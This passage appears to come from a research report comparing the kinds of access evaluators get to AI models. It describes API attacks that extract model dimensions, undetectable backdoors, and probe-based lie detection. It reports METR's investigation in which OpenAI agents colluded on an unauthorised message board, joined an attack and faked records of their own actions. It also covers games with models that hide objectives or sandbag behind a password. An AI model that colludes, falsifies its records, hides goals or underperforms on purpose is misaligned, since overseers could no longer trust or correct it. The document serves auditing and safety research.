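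$$Z = WH, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Z) \le d$$

The rank is the number of independent directions in which the logits vary, so sending more prompts can't raise it above $d$.

In the toy model, suppose two prompts produce the logits (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). A third prompt gives (5, 5, 0), which is the sum of the second list and twice the first. Every later prompt's logits can also be made by adding multiples of the first two lists, so the researcher concludes that the last layer has two activations. The same reasoning applies to real models because they have far more tokens than activations in the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues prove that it also holds for probabilities.

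The rank equals the width only if the prompts bring out every direction the model can use. Carlini and colleagues tested this estimate on six open models, whose widths they could check. For five, the estimate was exact or one too low. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 directions.

The same calculation recovers the final table of weights, but only up to an unknown transformation. Doubling all of the toy model's final weights and halving the activations would leave every logit the same, so it's impossible to tell from the logits which version is real. This table is also a small part of a model. In Meta's original LLaMA 7B, it has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million of the model's roughly 7 billion weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past this one layer.

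### What researchers recovered in 2024

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned full lists of logits. Several APIs returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let users set a logit bias. Two teams independently found that they could combine these two features to reconstruct the full list of logits up to a constant.

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

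| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson and colleagues had no such confirmation when they estimated the width of another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs, for under $1,000, and got a raw estimate between 4,600 and 4,650. They settled on about 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and because corrupted outputs would raise the raw estimate. That is a reasonable guess, but it depends on knowing how developers usually build models.

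Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Every defence has drawbacks for other users. Removing logit bias, for example, takes away a tool people use to block unwanted words or force a reply into a fixed format, and adding noise to the logits could make the model less useful.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from the theft of one layer, and left open whether such attacks are any worse than training an imitation on a model's replies. Charnock and colleagues still list this leak as a risk of giving external evaluators grey-box access. That risk is a weak reason to refuse a vetted evaluator, since the 2024 attacks mostly used features open to any paying customer.

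### Narrower interfaces

Finlayson and colleagues expected that removing the logit bias would prevent people from estimating a model's width, because nobody knew another way to reconstruct full outputs. Two years later, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, estimated the width without reconstructing full outputs. Their method needs no logit bias and only one log-probability per generated token. It uses the same rank argument, but must fill the table from a huge number of sampled replies.

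Across 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimate was off by 23% on average. It was exact for four models and within 10% for 12, but the hardest cases were off by 49% to 64%. The method also used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack, with a median of about 400 billion per model. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that would be $400,000 for a rough estimate of one number. The leak remained after the API restrictions, but exploiting it became much more expensive and usually gave only an approximate answer.

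Ellis and colleagues also used a model's response time, which isn't on any ladder of access. A model with more layers takes longer to read a long prompt. Given the correct width, they could estimate the number of layers and the number of parameters to within about 53% on average for models with at least three billion parameters. They ran all the models themselves. A busy commercial service could be much harder to measure because its hardware is unknown and its delays change.

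Golowich and colleagues extend the rank argument from single tokens to longer text. They built tables of logits from many combinations of prompts and continuations, and found that a few directions explained most of the variation. This let them approximate a model's response to one prompt by combining its outputs on unrelated or even nonsensical prompts. The method produced coherent text with OLMo-1b, a small open model. They point out that someone might use the same property to get around a filter that blocks particular prompts. If so, a developer who gives an evaluator logits but keeps the input filter on may reveal more than intended.

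Logits also carry some of the information in the activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) simulated an API that shows only the 20 highest logits, and small classifiers trained on those logits reliably recovered many of the tested attributes. The containment is partial because a researcher can read this information from the logits but can't overwrite the activations to see whether the model uses it. Log-probabilities can also help an attacker discover a hidden prompt, a problem that *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) addresses. Replies can reveal some of the training text, because models sometimes repeat passages of it word for word.

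### Leaks as a tool for auditors

Finlayson and colleagues argue that the leak does more good than harm, because outsiders can use it to check which model a company is serving. The set of directions in which a model's logits vary works as a signature of that model. In their tests on small open models, it distinguished one training snapshot from the next.

Comparing a model's logits and signature over time would help with a complaint from Bucknall and Trager's interviews, that OpenAI changed models without telling researchers. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the signature doesn't, the company has probably changed a hidden prompt or updated only part of the model. If both change, the company has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. Finlayson and colleagues think a similar comparison could detect the kind of small, added update that one team of interviewees suspected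 in OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

An auditor could also use a signature to show that a company is selling access to someone else's open model under its own name. A match is strong evidence, since two models are unlikely to share a signature by accident. But a mismatch doesn't rule this out, because the company could have fine-tuned the model slightly to change its signature.

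## Kinds of access that cannot be ranked

Anyone with a model's weights can compute its logits, and anyone with the logits can compute the log-probabilities. For many other pairs, neither kind of access provides the other. Mathematicians call such pairs incomparable, and they call a ranking with incomparable pairs a partial order. To show that two kinds of access are incomparable, researchers only have to find one question they can answer only with the first and one they can answer only with the second.

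### Five incomparable pairs

Suppose one researcher can fine-tune a model through an API and query the result, while another can read the original model's activations but can't change anything. The first can find out how many training examples it takes before the model's answers describe bleach and ammonia as safe to mix. The second can't, because activations alone don't show how further training would change the model. But the second can train a probe to check whether the original model represents a prompt as a test when its reply doesn't mention one, which the first can't do because the API returns only text.

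Reading activations and changing them are also incomparable if the tool for changing them is crude. In the bleach example, the last layer's activations are 2 and 1. A researcher who can only read them sees both numbers but can't tell what the second one does. Another researcher can't see either number but can set the second activation to zero. Doing this lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.245 to 0.107, so the dangerous answer depends partly on that activation.

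The second researcher could also work out the hidden activation if they could set it to any value and see log-probabilities. They could try values until the output matched the untouched model's. Only a value of 1 gives 0.245, so they would learn that it was 1. A developer who wants to keep the two permissions separate has to limit the changes researchers can make or the precision of the results.

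Access to a model's final weights can't be ranked above or below access to its training data or earlier snapshots. A researcher with the weights can test how the finished model answers any prompt, which can't be worked out from the data because the same data can produce many different models. But if the model solves a hard maths problem, the weights may not show whether it had seen the solution in training, while a researcher with the data can search for it. With earlier snapshots, a researcher can find out roughly when a model began to cheat on tests, whereas the final weights are only the end point of training.

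The fourth pair is text from a helpful-only model and log-probabilities from the safeguarded product. Suppose an evaluator asks for the steps of a cyberattack and the product refuses. If the log-probabilities show that it refuses with a probability of 0.999, it will fail to refuse about 1,000 times in a million requests, but the evaluator still won't know whether its instructions would work. The evaluator can test instructions from a helpful-only model, but those don't show how often the product would give such instructions. Charnock and colleagues class helpful-only models as black-box access and log-probabilities as grey-box access, which is supposed to be deeper, yet the helpful-only model is better for finding out the worst the model could do.

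Finally, access to weights cannot be ranked against access to deployment logs, the records of what a model did in use. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm that deploys an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider has the weights and training data, so it can test whether someone poisoned the fine-tuning examples. The firm has the logs, the prompts, the documents the assistant looked up and the records of its tool use, so it can check whether a corrupted document misled the assistant.

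Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the provider's access white-box and the firm's grey-box, and they assume that a white-box investigator can collect the deployment records too. In their own example, the investigator would need the firm's cooperation to do that, because what a particular client asked can't be recovered from the weights.

Someone with access to both the logs and the model's activations could learn more than two investigators working separately with one each. They could rerun the model on the exact text of a logged conversation and read the activations, which companies rarely save.

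### The order as a diagram

In this diagram, a line down from one kind of access to another means that the upper one contains the lower one.

```
              Final weights (with code and hardware)
        ┌──────────────┬──────────────┬──────────────┐
   Fine-tuning      Reading        Changing        Logits
   through API    activations    activations         │
        │              │              │       Log-probabilities
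        └──────────────┴──────┬───────┴──────────────┘
                       Model's replies

Connected to nothing:
training data, earlier snapshots, helpful-only replies, deployment logs
```

The diagram assumes that every interface also returns the model's replies, and it ranks one kind of access above another only if the first exactly contains the second. Only 12 of the 55 pairs among its 11 kinds of access can be ranked, whereas all 55 could be if the kinds formed a single ladder.

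Some more pairs of access types could be ranked if one type counted as containing another whenever it let researchers estimate what the other would show. For instance, someone with the weights can train away the model's refusals and get something close to a helpful-only version, though it may differ from the developer's own. The weights also produce only the model's replies, not those of the product built on it.

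### Backdoors that weights may not reveal

Weights are at the top of the diagram, but even someone who has them may be unable to answer an important question about the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company has planted a backdoor. With a secret key, the company can slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, and reverse the decision. If $\tilde h$ is the backdoored classifier, with outputs 1 and −1, the key lets the company turn any application $x$ into a similar one, $x'$, for which

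$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

Their first theorem applies to any classifier and to auditors who can only send queries. The backdoor uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only someone with the secret key can make. The altered classifier checks whether part of the application is a valid signature for the rest, and reverses its decision if so. If nobody can forge signatures, no auditor with realistic computing power can find even one application that the clean and backdoored versions treat differently. Even an auditor who has seen some altered applications can't make a new one. An auditor with the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

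The second theorem applies even to auditors who have the weights, the architecture and the training data. It covers classifiers trained with a method called Random Fourier Features, which generates many random wave patterns and then learns from the data how much each should count. The dishonest company runs this method correctly on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. They look random but contain a hidden pattern that the key exploits. If $h$ is a clean classifier trained in the same way on the same data, and $D$ is any efficient test that answers 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean", then

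$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\right| \le \varepsilon(n)$$

Here $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for any fixed $c$ as the problem size $n$ grows, so the test does almost no better than guessing. Showing the auditor the random numbers doesn't help either.

The proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. Roughly, this means that no efficient method can distinguish pure noise from noise with a faint repeating pattern in one secret direction. Support for the assumption comes from problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers also believe are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple neural network with one hidden layer, assuming that a different problem, Sparse PCA, is hard.

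These results are about simple classifiers, and they don't show that anyone has planted, or could plant, such a backdoor in a frontier language model. The team calls the second theorem a proof of concept. Backdoors planted by poisoning the training data are probably easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that auditors could often detect them, and the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) suggests the same.

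The theorems show that "white-box" access doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find everything. More inspection after training wouldn't solve the bank's problem, but the bank could supply the random numbers itself, or several parties could generate them together. Either would require a role in the training. Fine-tuning the finished model is less reliable, because the signature backdoor can survive it, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open to what extent the others can.

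### Six days at OpenAI

After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, investigators could read what OpenAI's agents had done but couldn't question the main model. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team was two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on contract to METR. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to deal with questions and gaps in the data, for a total of six days.

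OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they for internal use or only for testing?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they did?
6. Did different agents collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

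The first six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could query GPT-5.6 Sol, which was less central to the attack, with its cybersecurity filters off. They used it mainly to analyse the records. They couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, but they could ask for more data.

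METR used the records to answer many questions about what had happened. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions.

Who selected the records also mattered. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later searched for every agent that had used the board and supplied a set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. The investigators then tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages to transcripts, and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

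The investigators couldn't run new experiments on the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This limited the answer to the seventh question. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible by mistake, which suggests that the test contributed to their behaviour. With access, the investigators could have checked this by giving the same model solvable tasks and counting how often it still cheated.

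The agreement also excluded questions about how the behaviour arose during training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, but acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. More transcripts from July wouldn't replace training records.

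METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI could redact the published report and let METR quote only 30 passages in it, so the public had less access to the evidence than the investigators did.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators who work inside a company the same access as employees who do similar work. Equal access wouldn't have let the investigators query the model, because OpenAI's researchers couldn't query it either.

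The same paper describes an earlier METR project at Anthropic. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. The two projects are hard to rank by access because the evaluator at Anthropic could test defences that were still running, while the team at OpenAI could reconstruct a past attack.

### One item, several levels

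The investigators at OpenAI did not have even black-box access to the main model, but they did have the agents' records. Those records count as grey-box access under Dehghantanha and Homayoun's definition, which covers access to logs, prompts and tool records without access to the model's internals.

Schemes disagree about many other items too. In this table, a dash means that the scheme gives the item no clear place.

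| Item | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | White-box | Grey-box with the evaluator's data; white-box with a custom loss function | "System access", unranked | AL2 | – |
| Raw chain of thought | – | Black-box | Grey-box in the glossary; AAL-1 in the levels | AL2 | – |
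| Logits or log-probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box; full logits also appear under white-box | Grey-box in the glossary; AAL-1 in the levels | AL2 | – |
| System prompt | – | AL1 | "System information", unranked | AL2 | Grey-box |
| Training data | Outside-the-box | Topics at AL1; detailed breakdown at AL3 | White-box | Metadata at AL2; full data at AL3 | White-box |

Some of the disagreement comes from different purposes. Casper and colleagues put training data outside the box because it is information about how the model came about, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun group it with the weights because the model's owner usually holds both. But purpose doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since Brundage and colleagues treat chains of thought and logits differently in their glossary and their table of levels.

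In practice, the easiest mistake is to assume that the names AL1 to AL3 mean the same thing in Charnock and colleagues' scheme and in Hurel and colleagues'. Hurel and colleagues base their levels on Charnock and colleagues' but place raw chains of thought and system prompts one level higher. A developer who promises "AL1" as Hurel and colleagues define it could therefore withhold both, while an evaluator who has read Charnock and colleagues would expect to get them.

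### Three evaluators with the same level

Three invented evaluators, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are examining the same product.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can question the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can fine-tune it | Yes | No | No |
| Can read some activations | No | Yes | No |
| Has the system prompt and deployment logs | No | No | Yes |
| Time | 20 business days | 5 business days | 60 business days |
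| Can tell how easily training removes refusals | Yes | No | No |
| Can look for unspoken signs that the model suspects a test | No | Yes | No |
| Can tell what the product told customers last month | No | No | Yes |

Hurel and colleagues' table lists fine-tuning, partial access to activations, and system prompts at AL2, so all three evaluators have AL2 access if the deepest item decides the level. Yet none of them can answer the questions that the other two can. If each reported that it had AL2 access and found no problems, a regulator who saw only the level might count this as three confirmations of the same result, although each evaluator had looked for a different problem.

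Charnock and colleagues' levels are cumulative. None of the same evaluators has the helpful-only model or the training snapshots that AL1 requires, so none would qualify for any level. This rule is safer because a developer can't make up for a missing basic item with an impressive one. But it would treat Birch, who can read activations, the same as someone with no access.

The number of possible combinations makes this hard to avoid. If every package includes all the kinds of access that its items contain, the 11 kinds in the diagram allow 416 different packages, counting the empty one. There would be only 12 if the 11 kinds formed a ladder, with each containing all those below it.

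### Short names or full profiles

A profile would list each kind of access an evaluator had instead of assigning a level. Rules and contracts still need short names, because lawmakers can't easily specify which of 416 packages of access is enough for each kind of audit. Insurers and the public also need to be able to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one without studying a technical appendix.

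Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts, argue that without a common framework, developers restrict access because of security concerns, and evaluators don't get the information they need. Their first recommendation for governance is therefore to harmonise the language and the access tiers. Common tiers would also give developers and evaluators a starting point, so they wouldn't have to negotiate every permission from scratch.

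Hurel and colleagues rate the security risks of six types of access separately, from queries to computing infrastructure. An evaluator who can change a model poses different risks from one who can read its training data. The type of access also affects what an evaluator can find, so the audit report should state which types the evaluator had.

Staufer and colleagues have proposed "audit cards", reports that record both the level and the type of access. Goyal and colleagues, who describe this proposal, also argue that anyone deciding how much access an auditor needs should consider data and computing power at the same time. A useful access profile would therefore include the number of queries and the computing budget.

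*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to test results in general. Its cards have separate fields for the design of a test, its settings, who ran it and how complete the documentation is. A card with some empty fields is still usable, and readers can see what is missing.

A survey of existing reports covers more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the reports left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as temperature. Where developers and outsiders had reported matching results, developers had included 0.0% of these settings and outsiders 16.6%.

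These figures could also be an argument against profiles, since people who leave out the temperature may not fill in a long form about access either. Reuel, Chim and colleagues acknowledge that such forms have had little uptake, so their system fills in most fields automatically from published sources. This automation won't work for access terms that a company and an evaluator keep private. Someone has to write those down, and the company has to allow them to be published.

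A level probably works best as a minimum, with a profile as the record. A contract could name AL1, copy out its items, and list anything missing or added. The profile for the OpenAI investigation could be as short as this: "Main model: no queries. GPT-5.6 Sol: queries, with cybersecurity filters off. Records: about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and the message board. Infrastructure: data on request only. Staff: nine researchers interviewed. Time: six days. Publication: OpenAI may redact."

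## What each extra level adds in experiments

A profile records what an evaluator had, but the people negotiating it also need to know which items are worth asking for. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that Goyal and colleagues published in November 2026. They varied an auditor's model access, data and computing power, and measured how well the audit worked.

### How the experiments work

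The auditor in these experiments is a small neural network, which Goyal and colleagues call a probe. The probes in earlier sections read activations, but this one reads whatever the auditor is allowed to see, starting with the model's output. The team trains it on examples with known answers, such as replies labelled as lies or honest, and tests it on new ones. Three resources vary:

- **Access** ($\ell$) climbs the lower part of the simple ladder from the first section, opening hidden layers from last to first.
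- **Data** ($n$) is the number of queries or transcripts.
- **Compute** ($p$) is the number of parameters in the probe.

The team trains probes for every combination and records the score, $P(\ell, n, p)$. It then finds the combinations that score the same. Suppose 1,000 queries with no hidden layers scored the same as 50 queries with one. At that score, the hidden layer would be worth 950 queries, and a company that wanted to keep its layers private could offer the extra queries instead. If no number of queries alone reached the score, extra queries could not replace access to the layer.

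The results use two measures of success. One is mean absolute error (MAE), which is for audits that estimate a number, and a lower MAE is better. If the true values are 0.10 and 0.30 and the auditor's estimates are 0.14 and 0.28, the errors are 0.04 and 0.02, and the MAE is 0.03.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is for audits that sort cases into two kinds. The probe gives each reply a score for how suspicious it looks, and AUROC is the chance that a random lie gets a higher score than a random honest reply, with ties counting as half:

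$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{lie}} > s_{\text{honest}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{lie}} = s_{\text{honest}})$$

If three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two honest replies score 0.5 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in five of the six pairs of one lie and one honest reply, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

### Estimating a fairness gap

The first task, estimating a classifier's fairness gap, is similar to the New York City audits of hiring software. A classifier that accepts 40% of one group and 28% of another has a gap of 0.12. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of many sizes on synthetic data, then used probes to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries.

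Access to the classifiers' layers cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10.

The result for queries follows from ordinary sampling error. If an auditor sends $n/2$ queries for each group and the true acceptance rates are $p_0$ and $p_1$, the typical error in the difference between the two observed rates is

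$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{n/2}}$$

When both rates are a half, this equals $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for 4 queries and 0.1 for 100. A trained probe can do better because it has learned which gaps are likely. But the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so the main problem is having too few of them. Hidden layers can help only indirectly, by giving some indication of how the classifier would treat people the auditor didn't ask about.

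The result for compute is less informative. A person could estimate the gap by subtracting one average from another, but the probe has to learn to do this from a long list of inputs and distances between every pair of queries. For 100 queries, the list has 5,450 numbers. Even a probe with one neuron in each layer needs 5,457 parameters to read it, so the probes with nominal budgets of 500 and 2,000 parameters were the same size. Some of the benefit of compute probably comes from this awkward format and wouldn't apply to an auditor who calculated the gap directly.

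### Catching a swapped answer

In the second task, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's real response to a different input. A company could use this trick to make a biased classifier look fair. The probe has to detect whether a response belongs to the query, and the team tests it on classifiers it wasn't trained on.

With only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the amount of data or compute. Adding the logit raised the average AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer, nearest the input, added 0.05. The resulting average of roughly 0.69 includes probes with very little data. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but larger probes rarely helped.

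Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first layer helps because it keeps information about the input that later layers have lost. A probe given the query can check whether the first layer's activations look like a response to it. It can't do this with the prediction alone, because either answer is plausible from an unknown classifier.

How much an auditor gains from each level of access also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the developer substitutes an input that gets the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. In an earlier version, it substituted the nearest input with the opposite prediction. Those inputs tended to lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, so their logits were near zero, and probes could detect the swap almost perfectly from the logit alone. An auditor would therefore need only the second level of access to catch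 a developer this careless.

The experiment leaves out two easier ways to catch the developer. An auditor with the weights could run the query and compare the answers, which would expose the swap immediately unless the weights were false too. An auditor without the weights could send many related queries to the same classifier and look for inconsistent answers. The probe evaluates each response separately, so it can't detect inconsistencies between answers however much training data it has.

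### Detecting lies

The third task uses four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The transcripts come from the Liars' Bench dataset. In a typical example, a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asks whether Bishkek is the name of a city. The probe receives the question and reply but not the system prompt.

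The table shows the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes. Each row adds to the access in the row above. The percentages are depths in the network, with 100% at the output.

| What the probe can read | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.698 | 0.863 |
| Summary of log-probabilities | 0.727 | 0.904 |
| Hidden layer at 97% | 0.924 | 0.981 |
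| Hidden layer at 95% | 0.934 | 0.984 |
| Hidden layer at 90% | 0.936 | 0.986 |
| Hidden layer at 80% | 0.937 | 0.987 |
| Hidden layer at 60% | 0.942 | 0.993 |
| Hidden layer at 20% | 0.941 | 0.993 |

Averaged over all amounts of data, the first visible hidden layer added 0.13, and each later layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

A rise in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98 can more than double the share of lies an auditor catches. If the scores of lies and of honest replies each follow a bell curve of the same width, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 1% of honest replies, an AUROC of 0.90 would mean catching about 30% of the lies, and 0.98 about 72%. But if only one reply in a thousand were a lie, even the better probe would raise about 14 false alarms for each lie it caught.

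Layers added later may still contain useful information even though they brought small gains, because the first hidden layer left hardly any room for improvement and the probes received each layer in compressed form. Logistic regression, a simpler method, scored between 0.994 and 1.000 on all four models when Goyal and colleagues gave it the uncompressed layer at 97% depth. Mistral had seemed to keep improving with deeper layers, unlike the other models, but without compression it gained only 0.003 from them. Because the layer at 97% depth always came first, the experiment doesn't show whether that layer is special or whether any hidden layer would have done as well.

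The large gain from the first hidden layer also depends on the black-box auditor being weak. In these transcripts, a lie is a wrong answer to a factual question that the model normally gets right, and an honest reply is a right answer. Anyone who looked up Bishkek could catch the lie from the text. The text-only probe can't look anything up, and it gets only a compressed count of the word fragments in the sentences. The 0.13 therefore measures how much a hidden layer helps an auditor who can't check facts. A black-box auditor with an encyclopaedia might need no hidden layers for this task.

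Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim tested the value of internals more directly by comparing monitors with and without a deception probe's readings. Goyal and colleagues report that the white-box probes only weakly outperformed the black-box ones. A stronger black-box baseline may explain part of the difference between that result and the 0.13.

### New kinds of lies

An auditor looking for deception in a new model won't have labelled examples of the kind of lie it tells. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested the probes on three kinds of lie not used in training. In the first, the user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing an answer that it knows. In the second, it gives such a user the wrong letter on a multiple-choice question. In the third, it calls itself, for example, selfish when it normally calls itself supportive.

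With all the data and layers, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a probe with an AUROC of 0.67 would catch about 4% of lies while raising false alarms on 1% of honest replies.

| Kind of lie | Model | Text only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying knowledge | Llama | 0.539 | 0.559 |
| Denying knowledge | Mistral | 0.405 | 0.678 |
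| Denying knowledge | Qwen | 0.628 | 0.870 |
| Picking the wrong letter | Llama | 0.411 | 0.492 |
| Picking the wrong letter | Mistral | 0.455 | 0.471 |
| Picking the wrong letter | Qwen | 0.530 | 0.743 |
| False self-description | Llama | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| False self-description | Gemma | 0.654 | 0.793 |

Full access beat text alone in all eight cases, raising the average score from 0.54 to 0.68. But on wrong letters, the scores for Llama and Mistral peaked with log-probabilities, at 0.570 and 0.558, then fell to slightly below chance as more layers became accessible. More training data also lowered scores on new lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average at the levels with hidden layers. This is probably because hidden layers let a probe learn details specific to the lies in its training set, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

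Even the best score in the table, 0.870 for Qwen, may overstate how well the probe detects lies. Every lie of that kind is a denial, while many of the honest replies are some form of "yes", so a probe could score well by recognising denials. When the team kept only replies that denied knowledge, whether honestly or not, Qwen's score fell to 0.624.

Better access can't make an ideal auditor worse, because an ideal auditor could ignore the extra information. If a score falls when the auditor gains access to more layers, the method is at fault. In the manipulation task, a safeguard kept the probe's earlier solution unless the new layer improved its results on validation data. The lie task had no such safeguard, and one might not have helped, since the auditor could have checked only against the familiar kind of lie.

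### What the probes leave out

In all three tasks, the level of access is just the number of layers a probe can read. None of the tasks allows an auditor to fine-tune the model, change its activations, see its training data or ask follow-up questions. The lie task allows no questions at all, because it uses existing transcripts. Goyal and colleagues present their scores as a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, since a better method might score higher.

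Two of the tasks also use classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers. Researchers can train thousands of models this small, but a company's hiring system or language model is much harder to query thoroughly.

Probes with more access were also larger. Each added layer had its own block of the network, and the parameter limit applied per block, so a probe that read everything in the lie task had eight blocks instead of one. This probably made little difference in that task, because larger probes barely helped.

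The contour plots show the best of 64 runs for each combination, chosen by its score on the test data. A real auditor gets only one run and doesn't have the correct answers. In one setting with Mistral's text alone, for example, the best run scored 0.806 and the average run 0.777. Scores near 1 have less room to improve, so choosing the best run tends to understate the value of access. Moving from text to full access on Mistral raised the best-run score by 0.187 and the average by 0.206. The lie-detection figures in the tables above are averages, so they don't have this problem.

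### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training was scored, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, auditors with access to the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to an API did not.

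This game is weak evidence for white-box access on its own, though people often cite it as evidence. Only one team had API access alone. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance it would be that team. The teams may also have differed in skill. And the deeper access combined weights with training data, which are on different branches of the ordering in the previous section. A team might have succeeded by searching the data for descriptions of the flaws, without examining any activations.

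Nobody can settle this by rerunning the game with the same people, because they now know the answer. Researchers have since replaced human teams with AI agents, which can start each run without knowing it.

### Reading a model against training it

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a game in which a single team got more access halfway through. The blue team had to identify the sandbaggers among five versions of Llama 3.3 70B that a red team had prepared. The two sandbaggers did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three models were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to mislead the blue team.

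In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes on the activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. The probes had correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the models' odd habits also triggered them, and the team struggled to tell when to trust them.

In the second phase, the team could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored a sandbagger's full performance and exposed the sandbagger the team had missed. But the team's score rose only to two out of five, the same score it would have gotten by calling every model a sandbagger. Fine-tuning sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

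An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can accept that ambiguity, because the higher score is the one that matters. For that purpose, fine-tuning was more useful than activations in this game, but it needed the right data. Training on other tests, or training the models not to refuse, didn't reliably reveal the hidden ability, so an evaluator with a fine-tuning API but no correct answers to the relevant test might have learned little.

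The two phases don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the same team had already spent 160 hours on the same models in the first phase and got 80 more in the second. Taylor and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work better on password-locked models than on a model that underperforms without having been deliberately trained to.

### Comparing tools on the same models

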